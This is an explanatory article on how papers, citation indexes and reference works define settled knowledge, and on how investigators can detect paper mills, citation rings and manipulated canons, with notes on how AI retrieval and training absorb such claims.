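# AI-scale manipulation of citations, reading lists and reference works

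## How papers, citations and reference works define settled knowledge

Researchers cannot repeat every experiment their work relies on, so they take most results on trust. They judge what to trust by outward signs, such as whether a journal accepted the paper, other papers cite it, an encyclopedia repeats its claims or a lecturer assigns it. The works and claims that a field cites, teaches and builds on without re-arguing them make up its canon. A canon forms through many small decisions by authors, editors, database companies and teachers, with no central body in charge. Most of them assume that somebody else has already checked the work.

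People were exploiting that assumption long before language models existed. Businesses called paper mills sell fabricated or low-quality manuscripts, or places on their author lists. In citation rings, authors or journals agree to cite one another in return for money or favours. AI developers now train language models on the same literature, so a false claim that reaches the canon can also appear in a chatbot's answers.

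### From manuscript to permanent record

Suppose a surgical team reports that a cheap dietary supplement shortens recovery after an operation. If the claim becomes settled knowledge, it will usually do so by being published in a paper, cited by other papers and included in reference works.

The team may begin with a preprint, a paper posted publicly before, or without, peer review. Preprint servers check little. On arXiv, which mainly serves physics, mathematics and computer science, volunteer moderators check whether a submission is on topic, properly put together and of interest to scholars, but they do not referee it. First-time authors also need an endorsement from an established author, according to The Next Web. The research institute Data & Society describes this moderation as closer to "career review" than to peer review, because a moderator glances at a paper for signs that its author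 knows the field's literature and methods. A language model can imitate those signs fairly well, so the check is probably less reliable than it was.

Authors can replace or withdraw a preprint but cannot erase it. Under arXiv's rules on *Submission Version Availability*, each change creates a new version and the older ones stay public. The biology and medicine servers bioRxiv and medRxiv also keep the original. Under bioRxiv's policy *Preprint withdrawals* (2023), staff label the page "Withdrawn" and watermark the PDF of every earlier version. Copies downloaded before the withdrawal have no such watermark.

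Next the team submits its paper to a journal. *Responsibilities in the Submission and Peer-Review Process*, from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), defines peer review as critical assessment by experts who are usually not on the journal's staff. Reviewers advise the editor, who makes the decision and may reject a paper without sending it out, overrule the reviewers in either direction, or reject an accepted paper before publication if doubts arise. How far anyone examines the data depends on the journal. Some editors want an independent biostatistician to analyse a trial's data before they accept it, while others only ask the authors to state whether outsiders may see the data. Reviewers who have only the manuscript can judge whether the supplement trial makes sense as described, but not whether the patients existed. Some outlets skip review altogether, and ICMJE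 warns of pseudo-journals that claim to review papers, accept nearly all of them and charge the authors.

When the journal publishes the paper, the publisher registers a DOI (digital object identifier), a permanent code that leads to the paper's web page. Many scholarly publishers do this through Crossref, a membership organisation, and deposit the paper's metadata (title, authors, date and often the reference list) at the same time. A DOI confirms that an organisation published the item and takes responsibility for the record, but Crossref (2026) states that it is not a mark of quality. Crossref deliberately makes it easy to join. In one year, it admitted 2,322 members and declined 39 applications, 34 of which came in effect from a single organisation that it had already expelled, according to its October 2022 post *ISR part two*. It now has over 25,000 member organisations, and more than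 200 join each month, according to Crossref's *Member Practices*.

Only the publisher responsible for a journal, not the authors or their university, may create or change the Crossref records of its papers. This prevents outsiders from altering the records, but a dishonest publisher can still falsify its own. It can register sneaked references, which are in a paper's metadata but not in the paper itself, and databases that take their data from Crossref may count them. Crossref forbids this practice, along with running a paper mill and offering authorship or references for sale, in draft rules that it put to its members between August and October 2026. It plans to publish the final rules in December 2026. It will still not intervene in individual cases, and it reserves suspension and expulsion for compelling evidence of fraud, systematic problems, or members who make no reasonable effort to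 improve. A false record can spread widely because the tools and services that use Crossref's data send it over two billion requests a month.

### Citation indexes and the numbers they produce

A citation index, such as Google Scholar, Web of Science, Scopus or OpenAlex, is a database that records which papers cite which. It holds the citation graph, a network in which each paper is a point and each reference is an arrow from the citing paper to the cited one.

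The indexes select papers differently. Clarivate's in-house editors judge whole journals for its index, Web of Science. They apply the 24 quality criteria in Clarivate's *Journal evaluation process and selection criteria*, including an identifiable editorial board and evidence of effective peer review, and four impact criteria based mainly on citations. Only a publisher can submit a journal, and Clarivate removes journals that stop meeting the quality criteria. Google Scholar's software, by contrast, crawls the web for scholarly articles. An individual author need only upload a paper to a personal website and link to it, as Google Scholar's *Inclusion Guidelines for Webmasters* advise. Neither process includes a check that a citing paper supports, or even discusses, the paper it cites, so a citation in a refutation counts as much as one in a successful replication.

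A paper's citation count is the number of papers in an index that list it among their references. A supplement trial might have a count of 40 in one index and 55 in a broader one.

*An index to quantify an individual's scientific research output* (Hirsch, 2005) defines a researcher's h-index as the number h such that h of their papers have at least h citations each and the rest have no more than h. A surgeon whose six papers have 30, 12, 7, 5, 4 and 1 citations has an h-index of 4, because an index of 5 would require five papers with at least 5 citations each and only four have that many. One more citation to the fifth paper would raise the index to 5, but a hundred more to the first would not change it. Hirsch remarked that scientists intent on raising their h-index by citing themselves would naturally target papers just below the threshold.

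The same work offers a rough plausibility check, based on Hirsch's finding that physicists' total citations are usually three to five times h squared. The surgeon has 59 citations and an h of 4, which gives a ratio of 3.7, within that range. Adding citations only where they raise the index lowers the ratio, but in a record this small, a single such citation would raise h to 5 and lower the ratio to 2.4. The check could therefore be informative only for long publication lists, and even there a low ratio can have innocent causes.

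A journal's impact factor is an average. Clarivate's *Journal Citation Reports Reference Guide* (2026) gives the formula:

impact factor for 2025 = (citations made in 2025 to anything the journal published in 2023 and 2024) ÷ (articles and reviews it published in 2023 and 2024)

Letters and editorials can therefore add to an impact factor's numerator without adding to its denominator. In the guide's examples, a journal with 10 articles and 10 citations has an impact factor of 1.0, and one with 1,015 articles and 4,810 citations has 4.7. Ten extra citations would double the small journal's impact factor but leave the large journal's at 4.7, because Clarivate displays one decimal place. A single citation can also change a small journal's ranking. In Clarivate's sample category of ten journals, an impact factor of 1.6 is in the top quarter and 1.5 is in the next, a difference of one citation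 for a journal with 10 articles.

Committees use these numbers because they are quick to look up and seem to let them compare people they don't know. Hirsch suggested, "with large error bars", that an h-index of 10 to 12 might be typical for tenure at a major research university and 18 for a full professorship, but cautioned that a single number gives only a rough picture of anyone. ICMJE considers the impact factor "widely misused" in hiring, promotion, tenure and funding. Librarians also consult it when managing collections, and authors when choosing where to submit, so a journal whose impact factor drops may lose manuscripts and, if it charges authors to publish, income. Clarivate withheld impact factors from 20 journals in its 2025 release for excessive self-citation and for citation stacking, in which journals trade citations, according to Retraction Watch (2025), a news site that follows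 retractions. An early lead in citations also tends to grow by itself through preferential attachment, in which papers attract new citations in proportion to those they already have.

### Reviews, encyclopedias and reading lists

The claim that the supplement works becomes settled knowledge when people who summarise the field start to repeat it without arguing for it. A high citation count does not establish whether the claim is true.

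Researchers who write a review article choose which studies to include and how much weight to give them. In a systematic review they follow a stated search procedure and grade each study, but they mostly work from the published reports and seldom see the raw data. Panels that write clinical guidelines rely on such reviews. Almost anyone can edit most Wikipedia pages, and other volunteers may check that a statement has a published source, but few can check the source itself. A specialist encyclopedia usually commissions an expert to write an entry and has editors review it, and after that only the author and the editors can change it. Course reading lists often involve the fewest people, since at many universities the lecturer picks the works without needing anyone else's approval.

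A claim tends to lose its qualifications as it moves from papers into textbooks. After a trial of 60 patients at one hospital, researchers might write that a supplement "may shorten recovery." A textbook writer might later state that the supplement shortens recovery.

### Retraction

A retraction is a journal's formal notice that readers should no longer rely on a published paper. The editor issues it, sometimes at the authors' request. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals and publishers, revised its guidance in August 2025. The grounds for retraction now include authorship that nobody can verify, fake reviewers, paper mill involvement and citation manipulation, according to Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more*. COPE also tells editors not to delay a notice until a university finishes its investigation.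 If the concerns are credible but the evidence is incomplete, an editor can publish an expression of concern in the meantime.

Many retracted papers involve no fraud. Clarivate's *Journal Citation Reports 2025* notes that the reasons for retraction range from honest mistakes to intentional manipulation. If a team miscalculated recovery times in an otherwise valid study, the journal could retract the paper and republish a corrected version. ICMJE allows this, and *La retractación de artículos científicos* describes it. Mass retractions aimed at organised fraud sometimes include papers by innocent authors, and COPE recommends that editors offer these authors a fresh review before publishing the notices. A retraction alone is therefore weak evidence about anyone's motives.

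A retracted paper normally stays online, labeled as retracted, and Crossref expects the publisher to update the DOI record so that other databases can pick up the change. People who wrote reviews, encyclopedia entries or reading lists that already relied on the paper may never hear of the retraction.

### Retrieval and training

An AI system can pick up the supplement claim in two ways. The first is retrieval, which means looking up documents at the moment of answering. When a student asks an AI search tool about the supplement, software searches the web or a citation index and copies passages from the best matches into the model's input. The model then writes its answer from those passages, often with links. The tool's operator decides which sources the software searches and how it ranks them. Anyone who can get a page into those sources can supply a document for the software to find.

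Training happens before the question is asked, often months before. The developer assembles a training corpus, the text a language model learns from, out of web pages, books, papers and other sources. Filters remove duplicates and obvious junk, but nobody checks each claim. An algorithm then adjusts the model's numerical parameters so that it predicts the text better. What the model learns about the supplement is spread across those parameters and mixed with the effects of every other text on the subject, so there is usually no separate entry that an engineer could find and delete.

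The remedy depends on whether the false claim came from retrieval or training. An operator can fix retrieval by removing or labelling the paper, or by checking each result against a list of retractions, and answers can change as soon as the search index refreshes. Removing the paper from a training corpus helps only models trained afterwards. For a model already in use, the developer can train it further on corrected text or have it look up retraction notices when it answers, but either measure may fail on some phrasings of the question. A practical first test is to ask the question several times with search switched off. The model probably learned the false claim in training if the claim persists, and more likely got it from retrieved documents if it disappears.

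Data poisoning means placing text in a training corpus in order to change what a model says or does. A fabricated trial written only to win a promotion could distort a model's answers in much the same way, but it is not data poisoning because its author did not intend that effect.

### Three sources of contamination

Bad material enters this chain through careless error, fraud for career gain and deliberate attempts to steer what a field believes. People often present evidence of one as evidence of another, an easy mistake because readers can seldom tell the cause from a single paper.

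Careless authors want to finish the paper, and they miscalculate, copy references from other papers without reading them, or cite a work that nobody ever published, usually because a language model invented it. Their errors should be scattered, with no common beneficiary or direction, and they will often agree to a correction. Investigators may mistake some of these errors for coordination, because authors who have never met but use the same language model may make the same mistake, down to the same invented title.

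Someone who commits fraud for career gain wants a line on a CV, a higher h-index or a better impact factor, and may not care what the paper claims. A dull finding that no one will try to replicate suits this purpose best. The evidence points to who benefits. It includes citations that have little to do with the surrounding text but keep going to the same authors or journals, manuscripts on unrelated subjects built from one template, and author lists whose members have no history of working together. Such papers can still change what a field believes. If a dozen fabricated trials of the supplement all report a modest benefit because modest benefits are easy to publish, a reviewer who pools the results will also find a modest benefit.

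Deliberate steering reverses those priorities. A company, government or campaign wants a particular claim accepted, and the authors' metrics matter only as a means to that end. Its papers may be competently written and cite real, relevant work, so screens for templates and irrelevant citations could miss them. An investigator would look for supposedly independent authors whose conclusions favor the same side, undisclosed funding or authorship, and later encyclopedia edits and commissioned reviews that promote the same claim. Sincere scientists can also agree with each other, so agreement proves little without evidence of concealment.

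Motive can stay in dispute even with documents and years of argument. In 2025 a toxicology journal retracted a 2000 review on the safety of the weedkiller glyphosate, amid allegations that it was ghostwritten by people other than the named authors. *Retraction of the landmark glyphosate safety publication*, a guest editorial defending the review, says that a medical college had investigated the allegations and found no support for them. The defenders are hardly neutral, since some of them sit on the journal's editorial board, but their objection shows that an accusation of steering needs much more support than a retraction notice.

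A count of nonexistent references mainly measures carelessness. A count of papers that a screening method flags as suspect mostly measures fraud meant to advance careers, but it also includes some honest work that looks similar. Neither count is evidence that anyone set out to change what researchers in a field believe. However, the trade in manuscripts and citations makes it easier to try, because sellers don't need to ask why customers are buying.

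## Telling whether a field's canon has moved

A false paper that everyone ignores does little damage. According to *A Social Psychological Model of Scientific Practices*, the harm begins when the finding becomes accepted knowledge in a field and other researchers spend years and grant money on it. Anyone who suspects manipulation therefore has to measure both fabrication and acceptance, and then rule out the ordinary reasons why researchers in a field change their minds.

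### Signs that a work is canonical

*Publication bias and the canonization of false facts* (Nissen, Magidson and colleagues, 2016) describes what happens once a field accepts a claim as fact. Researchers take it for granted in new papers, journals lose interest in tests that only confirm it, and reviews and textbooks present it without alternatives. An investigator can measure most of these changes.

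A work's rank by citations is the easiest measure to get, but a raw count overstates how many people have judged the work independently, so the ranking should count groups of authors instead of papers. One method is to treat people who have recently written together as a single group and count each group once. If a paper has 48 citations from one circle of co-authors and 12 from 12 unconnected groups, it scores 13 and ranks below a paper with 30 citations from 25 groups. In the small literature on chlorinated swimming pools and childhood asthma, five of the six most cited authors worked in the same research group, according to *Selective citation in the literature on swimming in chlorinated water*. This isn't a sign of misconduct. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Citing Less Critically*, found that language-processing researchers often cite people close to them in the co-authorship network,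 especially when they agree with them.

It is useful to measure what share of recent reviews, textbooks and reading lists state the claim, and what share of those also mention an alternative. One group can write several reviews, so it also matters whether the reviews are independent. Teaching materials probably change slowly, so they are better evidence of an old canon than of a new one.

How authors cite the work also matters. Liu and colleagues sorted citations into supporting ones, which use a work as evidence, contrasting ones, which dispute it or try to improve on it, and mentions, which give it as background. In 1,746 conference papers, 21% of citations were supporting, 19% were contrasting and 60% were mentions. A work that is becoming canonical should draw fewer contrasting citations and more mentions over time. Since most citations are mentions, a high share of them in a single year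 is weak evidence of this. Liu and colleagues sorted the citations with a language model, whose agreement with the majority of three human readers was 0.60 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. An investigator should therefore also read a sample by hand.

Citation counts can understate the influence of the most canonical works, because authors name them without giving a reference. *Hidden Citations Obscure True Impact in Science* (2023) is about this problem. If a famous work's citations fall, searching full texts for its name can help show whether the field has dropped it or now takes it for granted.

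### Separating manipulation from ordinary change

A work can become more prominent without manipulation because new evidence supports it, its subfield has grown, or it describes a method that many researchers suddenly need. To account for these causes, an investigator can compare the work with papers of the same type, from the same subfield and year, that had similar citation counts when the suspected campaign began. Ideally, the investigator chooses these papers before looking at later citations, then removes the suspect citations and compares the remaining counts. If the target's lead disappears, the campaign inflated its citation count but probably didn't persuade other researchers. If independent groups also began to cite the target more than the comparison papers, and no new data or method explains why, the campaign may have worked.

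Trends from before the suspected campaign matter just as much. Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, analysed 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025 and found that most trends in scientific writing continued as before after language models arrived in late 2022. Reference lists grew longer in all five disciplines they studied. A paper's citation count can therefore rise while its influence stays the same, so ranks and shares are safer measures than counts. The researchers also found that biomedical papers seemed to become much more alike after 2022, which a hasty analyst could easily have blamed on AI. Most of that effect went away when they filtered out 105 stock phrases about such things as licensing and contributor roles.

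Language models may also be shifting the baseline. Liu and colleagues hid citation sentences in real papers and asked six models to write replacements. Of the replacements, 11% to 17% were contrasting, compared with 19% of the originals. If many authors let models draft their citations, every claim in a field will look less disputed, including those nobody has promoted.

Authors who have never met may also start citing the same papers. In *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?*, Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave eleven models from three companies random panels of 30 papers, drawn from a pool of 120, and let them cite at most ten per panel. The titles and abstracts were real, but the author names and years were false and the citation counts were hidden. The most cited tenth of the papers received 23% to 30% of the citations, compared with about 16% for random picks from the same panels.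 Models from different companies favoured largely the same papers. Eight human experts showed no comparable shared preference, although one of them did 41 of the 53 tasks. Similar reference lists are therefore weaker evidence of a citation ring than they used to be.

### How citations attract citations

A simple model gives a rough idea of what bought citations can achieve. Suppose a field has N papers with an average of m citations each, and an author needs one more reference. With probability c the author copies a reference at random from those already in the literature. Otherwise the author picks any paper at random. Paper i has k_i citations, so k_i of the field's N × m references point to it, and its chance of being the next paper cited is

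P_i = c × k_i ÷ (N × m) + (1 − c) ÷ N

Now write c as m ÷ (m + a), where a is a positive number. The two terms combine into

P_i = (k_i + a) ÷ (N × (m + a)) = (k_i + a) ÷ Σ(k_j + a)

where the sum runs over all papers in the field. This is preferential attachment. The constant a is the weight of a paper that nobody has cited yet, and without it such a paper could never receive its first citation. Golosovsky (2018), in *Preferential attachment mechanism of complex network growth*, traces the formula to Derek de Solla Price's work in the 1970s. Price set a to 1 for lack of any better guide.

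In a field of 1,000 papers with a mean of 10 citations and a = 1, the weights sum to 1,000 × 11 = 11,000, so an uncited paper has a 1 in 11,000 chance (0.009%) of getting the next citation. If its author buys 50 citations, its weight rises to 51 and the sum to 11,050, which makes the chance 0.46%, about 51 times as high. A classic with 2,000 citations has a weight of 2,001 and an 18% chance, so it is still about 39 times as likely to be cited next as the paper with bought citations.

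The 51-fold gain adds few genuine citations. If no new papers appeared, the paper with 50 bought citations could expect four or five of the field's next 1,000 genuine citations, compared with about 0.1 without the purchase and about 181 for the classic. A total of about 55 extra citations might help a promotion case, but it wouldn't change what the field believes.

The gain also depends heavily on *a*. It is about 1 in Golosovsky's measurements, but *Characterizing and modeling citation dynamics* (2011) gives an average of 7, at which the 50 citations raise the paper's chance only about eightfold. *Citation Statistics From More Than a Century of Physical Review* gives values between −0.28 and 0.37. A positive value in that range makes the multiple larger than 51, and a value of zero or less makes it meaningless. The classic's lead varies much less with *a*, and is 35-fold when *a* is 7.

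The model assumes that authors never read the papers they cite, so a paper's relevance and quality have no effect, and neither does a reader's suspicion of 50 citations from unrelated papers. It also ignores age. Golosovsky found that a paper's power to attract citations falls roughly with the square of its age, after a delay of a year or two. By that rule, a 30-year-old classic would lose its whole lead over a three-year-old paper with 50 citations. Golosovsky also cites large datasets in which attraction grows faster than the citation count, with an exponent of about 1.25. That would increase the classic's lead over a bought paper of the same age from 39-fold to about 98-fold.

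The same growth pattern also has another explanation. Golosovsky showed that if papers simply differ in "fitness", a fixed tendency to attract citations, their citation counts grow according to the same equation. Highly cited papers would then keep collecting citations because of whatever earned them the earlier ones. Bought citations don't change a paper's fitness, so under this explanation they would bring no further citations. Growth curves alone can't show which explanation is right, and the 51-fold figure holds only if citations themselves attract citations.

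### A claim that gained authority through citation

Citing can distort what a field believes, even when nobody pays for it. Greenberg (2009), in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, examined the claim that β amyloid, a protein associated with Alzheimer's disease, is produced in and injures the muscle fibres of patients with inclusion body myositis. The study covered all 242 English-language papers in the PubMed database that discussed the claim, and the 675 citations they used to support their statements about it.

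Ten papers reported the laboratory data most relevant to the question. Four supported the claim, all from one laboratory, and two of those probably reported mostly the same data. The other six weakened or contradicted it. Three of the six came from independent laboratories, which together had examined 35 patients. They found no affected fibres in 28 patients and five or fewer in each of the others, in biopsies that typically contain thousands. The four supportive papers received 94% of the 214 citations to these ten papers, or about 50 each, while the six critical papers received about two each. The laboratory behind the supportive papers had also written two of the critical ones, and those went largely uncited too, so the bias seems to have been against the finding rather than the laboratory.

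Greenberg also counted citation paths, meaning chains in which one paper cites another that cites a third. By 2007, 220,553 paths supported the claim and 28 criticised it. These counts need careful reading, because paths can multiply without any new experiment. If a review cites four data papers and 100 later papers cite the review, 400 paths run from the later papers to the data. Greenberg called this growth without new data "amplification". The paths do show that support was concentrated in a few reviews, since one review lay on 63% of them and four reviews by the same research group lay on 95%.

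Some papers misrepresented what they cited. Three described a study as confirming the claim, although it had found none of the protein in three of its five patients and only a few affected fibres in the other two. Over ten years, those three citations grew into 7,848 citation paths supporting the claim. In other cases, later papers cited an author's hypothesis as fact.

To test whether selective citing mattered, Greenberg built a simulated network in which papers that made the claim also cited the critical evidence available at the time. Five of the six neglected papers then became authorities, according to an algorithm similar to those search engines use to rank pages. The algorithm measures prominence in the network, so the result doesn't show whether scientists would have changed their minds. Greenberg did no experiments to test the claim, and a second investigator checked the extracted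 text and citations for only 17% of the papers.

Other fields have similar patterns. Papers that reported harm from bisphenol A, a chemical used in plastics, were 1.5 times more likely to be cited than papers that reported none, according to *Selective citation in scientific literature on the human health effects*. *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* describes how surgeons who favoured removing secondary tumours from the lung cited each other heavily, while an article questioning the operation received two citations. A lopsided citation network, like agreement among authors, is weak evidence of manipulation without evidence of payment or concealment.

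### When negative findings go missing

Nissen and colleagues modelled how the same thing can happen with results that never reach a journal. In their model, researchers test a claim repeatedly. Each test wrongly supports a false claim with probability α and wrongly contradicts a true one with probability β. Journals publish every positive result but only a fraction ρ0 of the negative ones. Readers know α and β but don't realise that negative results are missing. They update their belief by Bayes' rule, so each positive paper multiplies the odds that the claim is true by (1 − β) ÷ α, and each negative paper multiplies them by β ÷ (1 − α). Testing stops when belief rises past an upper threshold and the field accepts the claim as fact, or falls past a lower one and the field rejects the claim.

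With α = 0.05 and β = 0.4, which are among the values Nissen and colleagues tried, a positive paper multiplies the odds that a claim is true by 12 and a negative one multiplies them by 0.42, so it takes almost three negatives to cancel one positive. Suppose researchers test a false claim 100 times and get 5 positive and 95 negative results. If journals publish all the positives and a tenth of the negatives, readers see five positive papers and about ten negative ones, and those who began at even odds end up about 98% sure of the false claim. If journals publish a fifth of the negatives, readers see 19 of them and belief falls to about 2%. This agrees with Nissen and colleagues' own calculations for strict thresholds, in which a false claim was likely to be accepted as fact unless negative results were at least 20% as likely as positive ones to be published.

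Real publication rates can be lower than that. Nissen and colleagues cite an analysis of antidepressant trials registered with the US regulator, in which 37 of 38 positive trials were published as positive but only 3 of 24 negative trials were published as negative. Greenberg's case suggests that a negative paper nobody cites has about as little effect on belief as an unpublished one.

If someone added two fabricated positive papers to the earlier 5 positive and 19 negative ones, from which readers rightly reject the claim, and readers took them for independent evidence, the odds would rise by a factor of 12 × 12 = 144 and belief would go from about 2% to about 72%. Nissen and colleagues modelled something close to this by letting the true false-positive rate exceed the reported one, as happens when researchers try many analyses and report the one that worked. With a reported rate of 5% and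 a true rate of 25%, some false claims were accepted as fact even when journals published every negative result. Demanding more evidence didn't reliably help, and it sometimes made things worse when few negative results were published, because each extra paper was more likely to mislead than to inform.

In Nissen and colleagues' model, far fewer false claims became accepted as fact when negative results got easier to publish as belief in a claim grew and such results became more surprising. Journals may already favor surprising negative results to some extent. Whether readers respond to them is less certain, as *Affirmative citation bias in scientific myth debunking* suggests that authors' preference for affirmative citations works against criticism of an entrenched claim.

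The model has no citations, its readers are better at probability than real ones, and nobody in it loses interest and moves on to another question. Nissen and colleagues also limit it to modest facts that rest on one or two dozen studies. They exclude conclusions such as the human causes of climate change, which rest on vast research and have withstood well-funded opposition. A manipulator would have the best chance with a narrow claim that few people test and whose negative results are hard to publish.

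### Why large fields keep their classics

In *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, Chu and Evans (2021) studied the opposite danger, that a canon becomes too hard to move. They analysed 90 million papers and 1.8 billion citations from 1960 to 2014, across 241 subjects in Web of Science. They reasoned that overloaded readers and reviewers make sense of each new paper by relating it to famous ones, which pushes authors to cite the famous ones. They also reasoned that so many new ideas compete that none holds attention long enough to spread.

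"Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science" compared each subject's 50 most cited papers in one year with their ranking the next year. The predicted correlation between the two rankings, where 1 means the order didn't change, was 0.25 for a field publishing 1,000 papers a year and 0.74 for one publishing 100,000. In electrical and electronic engineering, the top 1% of papers received 8.6% of citations when the field published about 10,000 papers a year and 16.7% when it published 100,000. The share of citations going to the bottom half fell from 43.7% to just above 20%.

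The most cited papers seem to keep their lead as they age, even though ageing should erode it. In fields with about 100,000 papers a year, the most cited papers on average lost no citations from one year to the next, while papers just outside the top 1% lost about 17%. New papers were less likely to reach the top 0.1% in large fields, and those that did got there in under a year, compared with a median of nine years in fields with 1,000 papers a year. So papers did not enter the canon of a large field by slowly accumulating citations, which is how bought citations would have to work under preferential attachment.

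Fields usually grow as they age, and age alone might settle a canon. In the *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*, Chu and Evans controlled for calendar year and fixed differences between subjects. With those controls, a tenfold increase in papers raised the correlation by 0.09, about as much as 15 years of ageing. Going from 1,000 to 100,000 papers would add 0.18, a little over a third of the 0.49 in the headline comparison. Field size still seems to matter, but less than the headline figures suggest. Individual researchers also cited top papers more often when their field was larger, so the effect isn't only due to newcomers with different habits. A stable list need not mean a stagnant field. Molecular biology kept advancing even though its most cited paper, a 1976 method for measuring protein, had led the list every year since 1982.

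### Two predictions about a flood of papers

If Chu and Evans are right, a flood of generated papers should entrench the existing canon, because most of the new papers will cite the classics. Preferential attachment points to a different risk in small or new fields, where a coordinated group could promote the papers it chooses. Suppose a field has 40 papers with a mean of 5 citations, a leading paper with 30, and a = 1. Fifty bought citations, which made little difference among 1,000 papers, would give an uncited paper in this field a 17.6% chance of receiving the next citation, against 10.7% for the former leader.

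New fields may be especially exposed to manipulation. Newman (2008), in *The first-mover advantage in scientific publication*, found that the first papers in a field collect far more citations than later ones, largely regardless of content, and that the gap is often about as large as preferential attachment predicts. According to *Simon's fundamental rich-get-richer model entails a dominant first-mover advantage* (2016), the first paper on "scale-free" networks had 9.8 times the citations expected from the trend among 692 later papers on the subject. Golosovsky, however, notes that across many networks the link between age and citations is real but not strong. First papers may also be cited because they started something worthwhile, an advantage that a fabricated first paper wouldn't have.

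The evidence for hardening is also mixed. In the simulation in *Do "bad" citations have "good" effects?* (2023), increasing a literature from 200 papers to 800 made citations more unequal, as Chu and Evans would expect, but it also raised turnover by 26% and weakened the correlation between citations and quality from 0.95 to 0.74. Studies of AI use disagree too. When Liu and colleagues used models to fill in missing citations, the papers they supplied were 1.3 to 4.5 times as highly cited as the human authors' choices. But *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found that after scientists began using language models, the work they cited was on average 0.38 years younger and slightly less cited. This difference may be because the scientists could search for papers and overrule the models, whereas the models in Liu and colleagues' experiment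 worked without human input. Kusumegi and colleagues' data end in June 2024, before AI systems could carry out long literature searches by themselves, so their result may not describe current practice.

Both predictions could be true, each in fields of a different size. They differ in what an investigator should find:

| Measure | A flood hardens the canon | Coordinated citing lifts chosen papers |
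|---|---|---|
| Year-to-year correlation of the top 50 | Rises as the field publishes more | Drops when the campaign starts |
| New entries to the top 50 | Few | More, with early citations from few groups |
| Top 50 after removing flagged papers | Almost the same | Some entries fall out |
| Independent citations after the campaign ends | Same as for matched papers | Higher than for matched papers |

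Chu and Evans (2021) have published their figures for each subject and year, including the number of papers and the stability of the top 50. Somebody could extend the series past 2014 and calculate it twice, with and without flagged papers. If a large subject's top 50 is the same in both versions, flagged papers have probably not moved its canon, however many it contains.

The last row of the table is the most informative because it also tests whether citations attract more citations. Researchers would need a list of papers that received suspected bought citations, a matched paper for each, and a count of later citations from unconnected groups. They would have to pool many such pairs, because a single paper could easily gain five citations by luck. Golosovsky found that among papers that start with the same number of citations, the variance in new citations is more than twice the mean. Flagged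 cancer papers do attract extra citations, and suspect trials have changed some meta-analyses, but neither finding shows whether researchers cite a paper because its count is high or because its result is convenient. A natural experiment might separate the two. An index that drops a journal usually stops adding its new papers but still counts the citations in its old ones. Occasionally the index removes the old papers too. If the journal sold citations, the papers it cited then suddenly have lower counts, though their content hasn't changed. If independent authors then cite those papers less than the matched papers, and news of the scandal doesn't explain the difference, the bought citations had been attracting real ones.

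## Estimating how much of a literature is fabricated

Comparing a canon with and without flagged papers is useful only if the flags are mostly right. A competent fake reads like a genuine paper, so researchers can't count fabricated papers directly. They count visible traces, such as retractions, copied images, stock wording and advertisements for authorship slots. These methods find different papers and produce different errors, which is partly why estimates range from about 2% of all papers to more than 20% in some subfields.

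### What mills, brokers and editors do

A paper mill needs a manuscript, customers to buy authorship and a journal that will accept the manuscript. It may buy the manuscript from a dishonest scientist or produce it in house, according to The New York Times (2025). *Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research* (Scancar, Byrne and colleagues, 2026) describes manuscripts that mills probably wrote from templates, changing only the specialist terms. Mills may send one manuscript to several journals at once, and they often cite their own earlier papers.

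The price of authorship on a paper-mill paper depends on the author's position and on the market. *BuyTheBy* (2026) is a dataset of 18,710 mill advertisements containing 51,812 prices. The advertisements come from seven mills, which charged between $56 and $5,631 for first authorship, according to Retraction Watch's *Two publishers investigating studies claiming to predict blood type from fingerprints*. In Berroir's interview *« Si les éditeurs ne font rien, ils seront bientôt débordés »* (2026), a researcher who studies the mills says that some also sell citations and help with visa applications.

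Brokers connect the people who produce manuscripts with journals that will publish them. Richardson, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale are large, resilient, and growing*, used archived web pages to follow one broker that guaranteed publication in a list of journals. The list grew from 14 journals in January 2018 to 86 in March 2024. Scopus later dropped 13 (33%) of the 39 journals it indexed from the 2020 list, compared with 0.5% of all its active journals. The broker replaced a group of dropped journals on its website with new ones, which Richardson and colleagues call "journal hopping", so an index that reviews journals every few years will tend to be late in catching the ones a broker is using.

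Off-topic papers may be an earlier warning sign. In five of the listed journals, between 34% and 98.7% of the papers were outside the journal's stated subject, including one on roasting hazelnuts in a journal about HIV care.

Some journals knowingly work with paper mills, and others have a few editors who do. Mills have tried to bribe editors, and in a "hijacked" journal they control the whole editorial process. A corrupt editor can choose friendly reviewers or ignore hostile ones, so a mill doesn't need to deceive the rest of the journal's staff.

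### A small group of editors and many retractions

*PLOS ONE*, a large open-access journal, names the editor who handled each paper. Richardson and colleagues analysed 276,956 of its articles, including 702 that the journal had retracted, and the 18,329 editors who had accepted the articles. They calculated each editor's expected number of retractions from the number of papers the editor accepted each year and that year's retraction rate. They then tested whether the actual number was too high to be explained by chance. With so many editors, the test would flag some by chance, so they set the threshold to keep false positives to about 5% of the editors flagged.

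Twenty-two editors had accepted too many papers that were later retracted, and thirty-three had accepted too many that later drew comments on PubPeer, a website where readers mostly report problems in published work. The researchers flagged 45 editors in all, including some whose own submissions went unusually often to other flagged editors. These 45 made up 0.25% of the editors and handled 1.3% of the articles, but 30.2% of the retracted ones. So about 5.9% of the articles they handled were retracted, compared with 0.18% of all other articles.

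The 33-fold gap is partly circular, since the researchers picked many of these editors because of their retractions. Journals also investigate in batches, so an editor who comes under suspicion will have more papers checked. Neither practice easily explains the links between the editors. Twenty-five of the 45 had also written papers that *PLOS ONE* retracted. One group, active from 2020 to 2023 and based in four countries, sent most of its own submissions to fellow members. The journal has retracted more than half of the papers the group accepted, with nearly identical notices about authorship, competing interests and peer review.

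Even so, an editor can end up on such a list through carelessness, or by handling a subject that paper mills target. Richardson and colleagues had enough data to check the influence of subject only in cell biology, where their conclusion held. Fast acceptance was a weaker sign. Eighty-eight editors accepted unusually many papers within 30 days, but few authors were choosing to send their work to those editors, and *PLOS ONE* had once encouraged quick decisions.

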